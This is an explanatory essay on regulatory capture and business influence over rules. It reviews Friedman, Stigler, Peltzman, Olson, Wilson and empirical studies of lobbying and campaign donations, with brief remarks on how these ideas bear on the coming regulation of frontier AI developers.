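# Whether regulation can restrain profit-seeking firms that help shape the rules, and what this implies for AI developers

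## What does it mean for firms to influence the rules that bind them?

Business regulation is the set of binding limits that governments place on how firms may earn a profit, such as a cap on what a factory may release into a river or a ban on selling a drug until the company has shown that the drug works. Legislatures, government agencies and courts make and apply these limits, and the firms subject to them try to influence all three. Influence here means any effort by a firm to change a rule or its application, whether or not the public suffers from it. Scholars use the term regulatory capture more narrowly, for cases in which an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Much of the dispute over whether regulation can restrain profit-seeking firms is about how often influence amounts to capture, and how much of a rule's benefit remains when it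 does.

*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) gives the best-known account of the firm's part in this arrangement. Friedman, an economist, argued that corporate executives work for a company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the basic rules of society, including ethical custom as well as law. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's own interest warrants is spending other people's money on a public purpose, which amounts to taxing them without being elected. He held that business should pursue profit and stay "within the rules of the game", meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud.

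Fifty years later ProMarket, an online magazine at the University of Chicago, ran a reply by a writer who had once agreed with Friedman. The writer objected that companies lobby, fund research and give money to politicians, so they play by rules that they largely set themselves. A defence of Friedman at Econlib, an economics website, answered that he had general principles in mind, vehemently opposed special privileges, and had warned against combining economic and political power. This clears Friedman of favouring privilege, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Lobbying for a monopoly violates open competition, but a company can lobby for a weaker pollution limit without deceiving anyone or shutting out a rival, and its owners gain if the lobbying costs less than the weaker limit is worth.

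Standard economic theory mostly ignores firms' influence on the rules because it takes the rules as given. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) argued that firms with more market power are more able to shape the rules and have more need to, since they have more to lose from a hostile government. He feared a cycle in which firms use money to gain political power, then use that power to make more money. One of his examples, the East India Company, received a fifteen-year monopoly in 1600 and kept at least part of it for 233 years, helped by lobbying, bribes and a £3.2 million loan to the British Treasury. One chartered company is weak evidence about modern firms in general, but it illustrates how a firm can use the profits from a temporary privilege to get that privilege renewed.

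### Where a firm can push

A rule goes through several stages before it binds anyone, and a firm can try to change it at each one. In the United States, the first stage is a statute, in which Congress decides what to regulate, which agency will do it, and with what powers and penalties. A firm can try to stop the bill, or just to narrow the definition of who is covered, lower the penalties or add an exemption. Legislators are not obviously harder to sway than officials. In *Corralling Capture*, the legal scholar Engstrom noted that in 2012 both of Iowa's senators and two of its five representatives sat on agriculture committees. He also cited research finding that the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust decisions favoured firms from the districts of the legislators who oversaw it. Political scientists dispute how typical this is, and another study he cited found that most committee members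 held views close to the median legislator's.

Specialist agencies work out most of the details of policy, according to Dudley's *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* (2021). They do so through rulemaking, in which they turn a statute into detailed binding rules. The agency drafts a rule, other parts of the executive branch review it, and the agency then publishes a notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021), the notice must give the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or its subject, and the agency must let interested persons comment. The agency then revises the rule, which goes through a second review before final publication. During rulemaking, a firm argues about particulars such as the level of a cap, the method of measurement, when the rule takes effect, and the estimated cost of compliance.

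In some industries, such as banking, officials also supervise firms by examining them one by one, and a firm can change an official's judgment of it. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* explains that no set of rules can anticipate every risk, so examiners check compliance and also judge how well a bank manages its risks. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Quarles’ Conundrum of Bank Supervision* recounts how Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve official in charge of supervision, contrasted rulemaking, which is public and general, with supervision, which aims at particular effects in particular institutions under much looser procedure. A bank can appeal against its examination results, but regulators often settle disputes informally, through discussion between the bank and its examiner, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation*.

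Enforcement gives officials even more discretion. An agency that suspects a violation can sue, settle or do nothing, and American courts have long declined to review decisions not to enforce. The firm can press for a smaller penalty or for no case at all. Engstrom thought rulemaking was better protected from capture than enforcement because its procedures alert other interest groups, who can then warn legislators. His example was the Department of Justice's choice of which whistleblower suits to join under the False Claims Act, a statute against defrauding the government. Until he built the first large dataset of these suits, even the department's overseers in Congress had no overall view of its role. This made the decisions hard to monitor, but it doesn't show that anyone had captured them.

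The last stage is court review, where a firm can ask a judge to strike down a rule, delay it or read it narrowly. Companies that are frequently in court have an advantage over occasional litigants because they can manage many lawsuits together and fight hardest where they could win a favourable precedent. Engstrom also cited the contrary view that unequal resources matter less in suits over agency action than in politics. He concluded that legislatures, agencies and courts tend to share the same weaknesses, so moving a decision from one to another is not a simple fix.

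### What a looser limit is worth

A small model with hypothetical numbers shows when a firm would spend money at any of these stages. Let x be the amount of some harmful activity, and let the firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, be 20x − x². With no limit, the firm chooses x = 10 and earns $100 million. Under any limit below 10, it goes right up to the limit. Raising the limit from 4 to 5 increases yearly profit from $64 million to $75 million, a gain of $11 million. Raising it from 8 to 9 increases profit from $96 million to $99 million, a gain of only $3 million. In general, raising a limit of L by one unit is worth 19 − 2L million dollars a year to the firm, so a stricter limit gives it more reason to fight.

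Now suppose the firm can also pay to loosen the limit, at $6 million a year for each one-unit increase. Starting from 4, the next three increases are worth $11 million, $9 million and $7 million, so the firm pays for all three. The fourth is worth only $5 million, so the firm stops at 7, having spent $18 million to gain $27 million. If the regulator had started at 2, the limit would still have ended at 7, but the firm would have spent $30 million. If the limit had started at 8, the firm would have spent nothing to loosen it.

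That bleak result depends on each step costing the same. If the first step costs $4 million, the second $8 million and the third $12 million, a limit of 4 rises to 6 and a limit of 2 rises to 4, so the stricter rule stays stricter. The final limit depends as much on how steeply the cost of influence rises as on where the limit starts.

None of this shows whether the firm's spending is bad for anyone else. Suppose that each unit of x does $12 million of harm to other people, and count profit as a gain to society and harm as a loss. The best limit is then 4, which leaves society $16 million ahead. At 7 the gain shrinks to $7 million, and with no limit society loses $20 million. But if each unit does only $2 million of harm, the best limit is 9, and a firm that lobbies against a limit of 4 is helping society. The firm's profits, spending and arguments could be the same in both cases.

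### When influence becomes capture

Any definition of capture has to include a view of the public interest. Much recent work uses the definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). Capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests, either in the law or in its application.

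Carpenter and Moss held that capture comes in degrees. Weak capture reduces the public benefit of a regulation but leaves it better than no regulation. In the illustration with $12 million of harm per unit, a firm that pushes the limit from 4 to 7 cuts society's gain by more than half but still leaves the public far better off than no limit would. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or with a wholly new regime. If the firm pushes the limit to 10, the limit restrains nothing, while taxpayers still pay for the agency. The degree of capture depends on what the public gets, regardless of officials' loyalties, so Carpenter and Moss allowed that a rule made entirely to please an industry might still be only weakly captured. They expected some weak capture to be fairly common, and their contributors found capture far from complete in the mostly American agencies they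 examined.

Capture can also lead to either more regulation or weaker regulation. In entry-barrier capture, established firms seek more regulation to keep out rivals. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, suggested that Philip Morris had this motive when it lobbied for federal regulation of tobacco in the 2000s. Corrosive capture weakens rules or their enforcement. Carpenter and Moss gave a plausible example from the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they oversaw. The remedy depends on the type of capture. Repealing a rule that shuts out competitors may help the public, but repealing a rule that an industry has already weakened removes whatever restraint is left. Carpenter and Moss thought replacing such a rule was more likely to be the right remedy.

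A claim of capture, on their account, has to pass three tests:

1. It gives a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. It shows that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. It shows that the industry acted, with intent, to bring the shift about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

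Few claims of regulatory capture pass all three tests. One that falls short rests on a much-quoted 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal and that it would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. Later writers treated the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss replied that it records a prediction by one possibly interested observer. They named the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry into the American airline business, as the case nearest to meeting their standard, but found the proof incomplete even there. Wallach called their definition exceptionally demanding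 because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss accepted the risk of missing some real capture because they thought false diagnoses were the more common error.

The usual shortcut for judging whether firms shaped a rule is to look at who gains from it. George Stigler, the economist who held that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, advised scholars to infer a rule's purpose from its effects. But nearly every rule moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners almost always finds some. When large textile firms stopped asking for changes to an American workplace standard on cotton dust, one economist concluded that the firms now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss replied that inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or broad public support could equally well have kept it in place.

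*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) uses a mathematical model, with drug approval as its main case, to show that large, old firms can get faster approvals even from a regulator that no producer has captured. In the model, firms have equal political influence and equal quality, and the regulator slowly learns how dangerous a drug is from noisy trial results. Because approval is hard to reverse, the regulator waits until the benefit of approving exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more. It has less left to learn about a firm that has submitted many products, so it decides sooner, even if that firm's safety record is below average. The first drugs for a disease also face shorter waits, because organised patients press for a treatment, and larger firms often arrive first. An observer would therefore see faster approvals for big companies with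 or without capture, though Carpenter did not claim that real drug regulators are free of industry influence, which could add to these advantages.

Lobbying does not prove capture either. American agencies invite comment from the people a rule will affect, and a firm often knows things the agency does not, such as what a control device costs or whether a deadline is feasible. An agency that changes a rule after hearing a sound argument has done its job. Wallach criticised one study in the volume for inferring capture from an industry's heavy participation and consistent success, since the industry would have the same record if it had persuaded the agency on the merits. He also had a political worry, that people who call an agency captured can avoid explaining why its policy is wrong. Even the writer in ProMarket, who wanted to bar corporations from all other political activity, would let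 them lobby for their commercial interests if they did so publicly.

Governments are now writing the first binding rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies could gain or lose large sums depending on where the limits are set, and they know more about their systems than the officials who would regulate them. Much of the detail is still unwritten, so they can try to shape it at every stage from statute to court review.

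## Why can an industry win rules that most voters would reject?

Legislatures pass rules that raise prices to benefit a few firms, even though an industry's customers nearly always outnumber its owners and workers and could outvote them. Most explanations start from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson asked why some groups organise to pursue a shared interest and others don't.

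Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $5 a year and brings each of ten firms $30 million. Consumers lose $500 million and the firms gain only $300 million. But a consumer has little reason to spend an evening studying a rule to save $5, while each firm can afford full-time lobbyists. If a consumer did campaign against the rule, most of the benefit would go to people who had done nothing. This is an example of the free-rider problem, in which each member of a group would rather leave the work to others because they share the benefit whether or not they help.

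The ten firms face the same problem in a milder form. If a lobbying campaign costs $40 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but any two could split the cost and still profit. If 10,000 firms shared the $300 million, each would gain only $30,000, and more than 1,300 of them would have to split the cost to profit. Olson concluded that small groups with large individual stakes organise most easily. Large groups usually have to offer something that only members can get, such as cheap insurance or a trade journal.

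### Regulation as something an industry buys

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works primarily for its benefit. In his account, political parties supply regulation, and industries provide votes and resources in return, including campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Voters can't easily stop this exchange because they choose between parties, each with positions on hundreds of issues, and have little reason to learn about most of them. A representative who turns down ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to replace him. He can't make up for this by winning over opponents of oil import quotas, farm subsidies or airport subsidies, since few of them care enough to vote on those issues.

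Stigler listed four benefits that an industry may seek from the state:

1. A direct subsidy, such as the $1.5 billion in air mail payments that American airlines received through 1968.
2. Control over the entry of new rivals.
3. Measures that hold back substitutes or promote complements. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
4. Price-fixing backed by law, which is useful when an industry has too many firms to hold up a price by themselves.

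Cash subsidies are less useful to an industry than they look, because they attract new firms that then claim a share. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Part of his evidence was a study of federal deposit insurance, which found that the agency's power to refuse insurance to new banks had cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 percent.

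He tested the theory on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and the limits varied a great deal. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul business, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler fitted this equation, once for four-wheel trucks and once for six-wheel trucks:

weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm population) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of highways with a high-quality surface)

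All three variables were statistically significant and had the expected sign. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers had more trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. The railroads' influence was easy to see in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served only one could carry 14,000.

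The regression is weaker evidence than it looks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relayed a rival explanation from Carpenter, the political scientist cited earlier on drug approval and capture. Sparsely populated states have long rail hauls because goods must travel farther, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. A legislature that cared only about safety might therefore produce the same correlation. Stigler's road variable also represented the public's interest in undamaged highways, so even in his account the weight limits reflected more than a contest between farmers and railroads.

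His second test, on occupational licensing, gave weaker results. A licence keeps out competitors, so Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier where it had more members and where more of them lived in large cities, which would make them easier to organise. Nine coefficients were significant with the expected sign, but more than half were not significant, and many of those had the wrong sign. When he pooled the occupations, urbanisation mattered but the number of members did not. Stigler called the results "not robust" and partly blamed crude data. The results were somewhat better when he compared occupations with one another. Licensed ones had higher incomes and worked less often for businesses, which have a reason to resist licensing. But Carrigan and Coglianese pointed out that earlier licensing of urban occupations could also mean that states acted where customers most needed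 protection from bad practitioners.

Stigler's wording has drawn as much criticism as his data. In *Capturing Regulatory Reality*, Carrigan and Coglianese (2016) argued that he came close to suggesting an iron law of business control, and that no such law exists. Businesses often fight costly rules and lose. But Stigler also wrote that not every large industry gets what it wants, and he described ways in which politics dilutes an industry's gains. For example, the government gave the smallest refiners the largest share of the oil quotas relative to their size. His theory is more believable as a description of a strong tendency than as a law.

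Carpenter's main complaint was that a rule's effects don't reveal its purpose, but he also raised a historical objection in an essay that Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues reprinted in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 raised the cost of entering the business, yet the drug companies that stood to gain most from them fought both hard. Perhaps the companies misjudged their interests, or perhaps the costs of complying outweighed the protection. Either way, it is hard to say that their influence produced those laws.

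### Why the industry rarely gets everything

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and reached a milder conclusion. In the model, a regulator sets the price that wins the most political support. Producers give more support as their profit rises, and consumers give less as the price rises.

Let p be the price, π(p) the industry's profit at that price, and M the regulator's political support. A small price increase directly loses some consumers' support; call the loss per dollar L. It also adds π′(p) to profit, and each dollar of profit brings in some support; call that G. The regulator raises the price until the gain and the loss are equal:

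G × π′(p) = L

If consumers object to higher prices at all, L is positive, so π′(p) must also be positive. This means a slightly higher price would still increase profit. At the monopoly price, profit has stopped rising and π′(p) is zero, so the regulator always sets a lower price than that.

Suppose each unit costs $2 to make and consumers buy 12 − p million units a year at a price of p dollars. Annual profit in millions of dollars is then (p − 2)(12 − p). Competition would hold the price at $2 and profit at zero, while a monopolist would charge $7 and earn $25 million. Suppose also that each dollar added to the price loses the regulator as much support as $4 million of profit would gain. Profit rises at a rate of 14 − 2p million dollars per dollar of price. That rate falls to $4 million at a price of $5, so the regulator stops there and the firms earn $21 million. Raising the price to $7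 would add $4 million of profit but lose as much support as $8 million would gain. The regulator would allow $7 only if consumers didn't react at all, and would hold the price at $2 only if they reacted at least two and a half times as strongly.

Whether this price hurts the public depends on what the price would be without the regulator. If the industry would otherwise be a monopoly, regulation lowers the price from $7 to $5. If it would otherwise be competitive, the same regulator, facing the same pressures, raises the price from $2 to $5. The second case is strong capture, because the public would be better off with no regulation.

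Peltzman also concluded that a regulator gains least from regulating an industry with a few competing firms, because its price already lies between the competitive and monopoly levels. This might explain why governments regulated both railroads and taxicabs. He expected regulators to favour producers in depressions and consumers in booms, and to split groups up where they could, so that some customers got subsidised service at the expense of others. He argued that high profits don't prove capture, because when costs fall or demand grows, a regulator who wants support from both producers and consumers will allow higher profits and lower prices together. He conceded that his model couldn't explain why governments had left so many retail and manufacturing markets alone.

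A study that helped turn economists against the older, more favorable view of regulation later proved faulty. In 1962 Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in regulated and unregulated American states and found a difference of less than 5 percent. Peltzman reported in an essay in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that they had miscoded the variable for regulation and used the wrong kind of logarithm. With the errors fixed, the same data implied that regulation had lowered prices by about a quarter. That estimate was statistically weak, and later research replaced it, but it fits the prediction that regulators hold a monopoly's price down.

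### Rival groups and politicians' prices

Peltzman's regulator balances producers against consumers. Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, focused instead on the competition between the groups. Every group has free riders, so a group's influence depends on how well it controls them compared with its opponents. Waste also affects how much pressure each side applies. Suppose a programme takes $100 from taxpayers and $90 of it reaches the subsidised group. If waste grows so that only $60 arrives, the group has less reason to lobby. If instead taxpayers must give up $140 for the group to receive $90, they have more reason to resist. Becker concluded that the same competition produces both favours for the powerful and rules that correct market failures, since a rule whose gains exceed its losses has more support relative to its opposition.

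Some wasteful rules survive for decades, although Becker's argument implies they should be hard to keep. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, suggested that a group may prefer a wasteful policy if its power depends on its numbers. Farmers who took a one-off payment might leave farming, and those who remained would have fewer votes to defend the next payment. Price subsidies keep people in farming and draw others in. Stigler's oil refiners, by contrast, wanted as few newcomers as possible. The difference may depend on whether an industry supports politicians mainly with votes or mainly with money.

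Later economists tried to measure what politicians charge. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, modelled trade policy as an auction in which each organised industry offers contributions that depend on the tariffs it gets. The government then chooses the tariffs that maximise

C + aW

where C is total contributions, W is the welfare of voters as a whole, and a is how heavily the government weighs a dollar of welfare against a dollar of contributions. If a were zero, the government would care only about the money.

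In *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, Goldberg and Maggi (1997) fitted this model to American trade barriers in 1983. The pattern of protection matched the model's basic predictions. They estimated *a* at between 50 and 88, which they thought surprisingly high. Taken literally, it means the government would have wanted at least $50 in contributions for every dollar of welfare it destroyed.

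A government with these priorities avoids very wasteful favours, but it will still sell ones that take a lot from consumers and waste little. This is because W adds up everybody's gains and losses, so a dollar that moves from shoppers to a steel company cancels out. If a tariff moved $10 million from consumers to an industry and wasted another $100,000, a government with an a between 50 and 88 would ask for $5 million to $8.8 million, and the industry could pay and still come out ahead. If the tariff wasted $1 million, the government would ask for at least $50 million and the industry would give up.

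The estimate also depends on the model. Facchini, Van Biesebroeck and Willmann (2005), in *Protection for Sale with Imperfect Rent Capturing*, allowed for domestic interests not receiving all the gains from protection, and still found a large weight on welfare. But Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, questioned whether the usual test can distinguish the Grossman–Helpman model from a simpler one in which governments protect organised industries when imports surge. *Costly Revenue-Raising* noted that the Grossman–Helpman model also fits data from Turkey, Australia and India, but that none of the tests can prove that the model produced the data.

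### Officials who keep quiet

Most of these models treat the government as one actor. Real legislatures delegate to agencies because agencies can find out things that legislators can't. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole based their model in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) on that fact.

In a simplified version, a utility with good technology can provide a service for $10 million a year, while one with poor technology needs $14 million. Congress can see what the firm spends but not what it could have spent. Congress wants the service whichever technology the firm has, so it offers a fixed $14 million, and a firm with good technology keeps $4 million. Congress also has an agency that sometimes finds proof that the technology is good. The agency can't forge this proof, but it can hide it. The firm would pay up to $4 million to keep the proof hidden, perhaps through later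 jobs for the agency's officials.

Congress can respond by rewarding the agency at least as much for proof as the firm does for silence. It can also reduce the firm's hidden profit by reimbursing actual spending instead of paying a fixed sum. With no hidden profit to protect, the firm has no reason to buy the agency's silence, but it also has no reason to keep its spending down to $10 million. So the possibility of capture makes regulation less efficient even when nobody bribes anyone. In the model, an interest group also has more power when it gains from keeping the legislature ignorant, because an official can stay silent far more easily than he can invent evidence.

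### The problem of deregulation

A few years after Stigler published his theory, American governments began abolishing the rules it explained best. Between 1975 and 1980, regulators and Congress deregulated brokerage commissions, airline fares and routes, and much of trucking and the railroads. Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, argued that theories of regulation as private gain explained none of these changes well. If trucking companies had been strong enough to get entry controls and keep them for forty years, it was hard to see why they suddenly lost them.

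Levine proposed reviving the older public-interest theory in a modified form. In his version, Congress and agencies try to serve the general welfare. They are sometimes misled by firms, but tend to correct the mistake once it becomes public. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's history in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) fits this fairly well. According to McDonnell's summary in *What caused airline deregulation*, industries had captured the agencies, but politicians used public hearings to expose the protectionism, economists supplied the analysis, and presidents appointed reformers to run some of the agencies.

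In 1970 and 1971, Peltzman worked for President Nixon's economic advisers on a plan to let railroads and trucking companies compete. In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, he recalled that the truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the shippers and railroads who stood to gain did little. Olson would have expected this of the shippers, but not of the railroads, which were few and large. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the planners that most members had truckers and a union local in their districts, so the plan had to be dropped, and it was. After Ford became president in 1974, he told his own advisers to make transport deregulation their top priority. Within five years of that order, Congress had enacted everything on the 1971 agenda.

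Peltzman argued that reform came because the old arrangement had become too expensive. Inflation made falling prices in a large industry politically valuable, and the government was paying billions of dollars to cover the losses of bankrupt railroads. He concluded that capture theories explain how existing agencies behave much better than why agencies appear or disappear. Trucking firms also kept their power in some places. A decade after the federal reform, many states still regulated trucking within their borders much as before.

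New regulation was just as hard to explain with Stigler's theory. In the same years, Congress passed environmental and consumer laws that industry opposed. According to ProMarket, Peltzman himself admitted that the theory has no place for public-interest advocates, although groups such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club clearly help shape environmental rules.

### When voters are paying attention

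In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted these cases by whether people expect a rule's benefits and costs to fall on a few or be spread over many.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's term | Usual course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Spread out | Client politics | The industry gets its rule with little opposition |
| Spread out | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | The industry resists, and the rule passes only if someone rouses the public |
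| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Organised groups fight and bargain |
| Spread out | Spread out | Majoritarian politics | No group has much reason to organise, and general opinion decides |

Stigler's entry controls and occupational licences are client politics. Most rules that limit pollution or require safer products fall under entrepreneurial politics, where, by Olson's logic, the firms that would have to pay have the advantage. Wilson thought such rules pass when a skilled advocate, often helped by a scandal or disaster, makes a scattered public care. Ralph Nader did this for car safety. He published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, General Motors had investigators look into his private life, and Congress passed a federal safety law in 1966 after the story came out. Wilson's categories depend on what people believe about costs and benefits, so firms and campaigners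 also fight over which category a rule belongs in. An industry would much rather voters think a rule will raise their bills than think it will cut the industry's profits.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper emphasizes salience, meaning how much voters notice and care about an issue. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow the subject, so politicians gain little by mastering it and defer to managers, who know it well. Managers in all four countries largely got the rules they wanted, though they did not all want the same ones. Executive pay is also a matter of corporate governance, but it angers voters, and managers found it much harder to keep politicians out of it. In Culpepper's view, business wins on issues few voters follow mainly through expertise and access, which count for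 less once the issue might decide an election.

His argument helps explain why an industry can lose a vote in the legislature and still do well afterwards. A disaster may hold the public's attention long enough for a statute to pass, but the agency then spends years settling definitions, test methods and deadlines, and hardly anyone except the affected firms reads the drafts. But an angry public can also demand a rule that costs far more than it saves, and an industry that objects may be right.

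Firms can also profit from public concern. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with state bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists campaign openly for the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never need to meet, and a politician who votes for the ban can defend it without mentioning the bootleggers. Owen, in *What Makes Reform Happen*, observed that people with a financial stake in a regulatory decision typically present their case in terms of equity and efficiency. Firms in the bootleggers' position also benefit from sincere supporters who are already arguing for the rule.

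In a well-known example from American air pollution law, new coal-fired power plants had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases, after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. The requirement applied even to plants that burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air. Coal companies and miners in the eastern states, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner coal from the West. Both groups wanted a rule, and the coal producers influenced which one was adopted. The rule cut pollution, as the environmental groups wanted, but it also kept power companies from simply burning cleaner coal instead of installing scrubbers, which was often the cheapest way to cut pollution.

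## How much do lobbying, hiring and information change the rules?

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure how much firms gain from influence, and their estimates range from almost nothing to a return of 22,000 percent. Much of the spread arises because some researchers compared a firm's spending with its gains, while others tested whether the spending changed the outcome. A firm can profit from spending that barely changes its odds of success. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, partly because lobbyists, campaign donors and people who comment on proposed rules leave public records there.

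### Lobbying

The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 gave companies one year to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of the usual 35 percent. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), Alexander, Mazza and Scholz compared what firms saved with what they had spent lobbying for the provision, and calculated a return of more than 22,000 percent, or $220 for every $1. Their sample included 93 large firms that spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion, according to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009). The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion.

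This calculation attributes the whole saving to lobbying, which assumes Congress would certainly have rejected the provision without it. Some firms might also have left their profits abroad rather than pay 35 percent, in which case they saved less than the figures imply. And companies that hadn't lobbied could use the low rate too. Even so, the lobbying was worth its price if it raised the provision's chance of passing by just half a percentage point, since half a percent of the 93 firms' $62 billion saving is $310 million. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (2009) that nobody knows whether the return was typical, because it is usually impossible to estimate the direct benefit of lobbying. WFIT (2012), a public radio station, pointed out that some companies probably lose money on it.

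*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) estimates how much lobbying changes a policy's odds of becoming law, using 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008. Kang followed policies rather than bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. For example, a solar tax credit from a failed energy bill became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Congress enacted 45 of the policies. Energy companies and trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying over the two years, but they had to disclose only their total spending, not what they spent on each policy. Kang therefore estimated the spending on each policy with a model in which coalitions of coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy firms each spend money until another dollar of lobbying would bring in only a dollar of expected benefit.

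On these estimates, lobbying changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points. A coalition with no opponents would have to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points, and rival lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of the direct effects. Yet the average return was between 137 and 152 percent, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. A 1.2-point increase in the chance of winning $500 million is worth $6 million, twice the $3 million minimum. The model assumes that firms spend sensibly, so its results aren't independent evidence that they do. The average also includes 387 policies that never got out of committee, and the effects on a few of the others could be much larger.

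Lobbying may have had a much larger effect on the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. The House passed it in 2009, but the Senate never did. The economist Ashwin Rode and a colleague tracked the bill's chances with a prediction market, where traders bet on whether climate legislation would pass. They compared changes in those odds with changes in share prices to estimate how much each firm stood to gain or lose, then matched the estimates to lobbying records. According to EPIC's *Ashwin Rode*, a page at the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, firms earned average returns above 400 percent and together cut the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reported that firms that expected to lose money lobbied more effectively than firms that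 expected to gain.

Opponents of change have an advantage in American lawmaking because they need to stop a bill at only one stage. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues saw this repeatedly in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew a random sample of 98 issues on which interest groups were lobbying, interviewed the lobbyists, and followed each issue for four years. Most attempts to change policy failed. The side with more money and staff did not reliably win, partly because companies, unions and campaign groups joined mixed coalitions, which often left the two sides similarly well funded. They also argued that existing policy reflects earlier contests. If wealthy groups got most of what they wanted decades ago, they will rarely win anything new, and a study of policy change will find that wealth predicts very little.

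Investors seem to think lobbying is valuable. When Congress tightened the rules for lobbyists in 2007, share prices did worse at firms that lobbied more relative to their size, according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. But investors could have been wrong about the value of lobbying.

### Campaign money

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies give so little to politicians when governments hand out so much. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) illustrates the puzzle with the sugar industry. An earlier study estimated that a 1985 House vote to keep the sugar subsidy, which passed 267–146, would have failed 203–210 without the industry's donations. On that estimate, $192,000 in donations secured more than $5 billion in subsidies over five years.

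If donations regularly earned returns like that, other companies would rush to donate. But 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies didn't have a political action committee (PAC), through which a company's managers can legally pool donations to candidates. Corporate PACs that gave to a legislator gave about $1,400 on average, although the limit was $10,000. Ansolabehere and his colleagues concluded that most donors are individuals who give for much the same reasons people give to charity.

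Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether donations affect votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. Their own analysis used the US Chamber of Commerce's scores for how often each House member voted with business from 1978 to 1994. In the simplest version, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with more than 30 points when the seat changed parties. Even the 2 points probably exaggerated the effect, since businesses give to legislators who already agree with them. When they looked at how the same legislator's votes changed as donations rose and fell, the effect disappeared.

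Donors may want access to policymakers rather than votes. In 2016 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with some of its members, all of whom were donors. The group randomly described them to each office as either local donors or local constituents. Senior policymakers were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they expected donors. Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than the vote studies, but the experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any policy.

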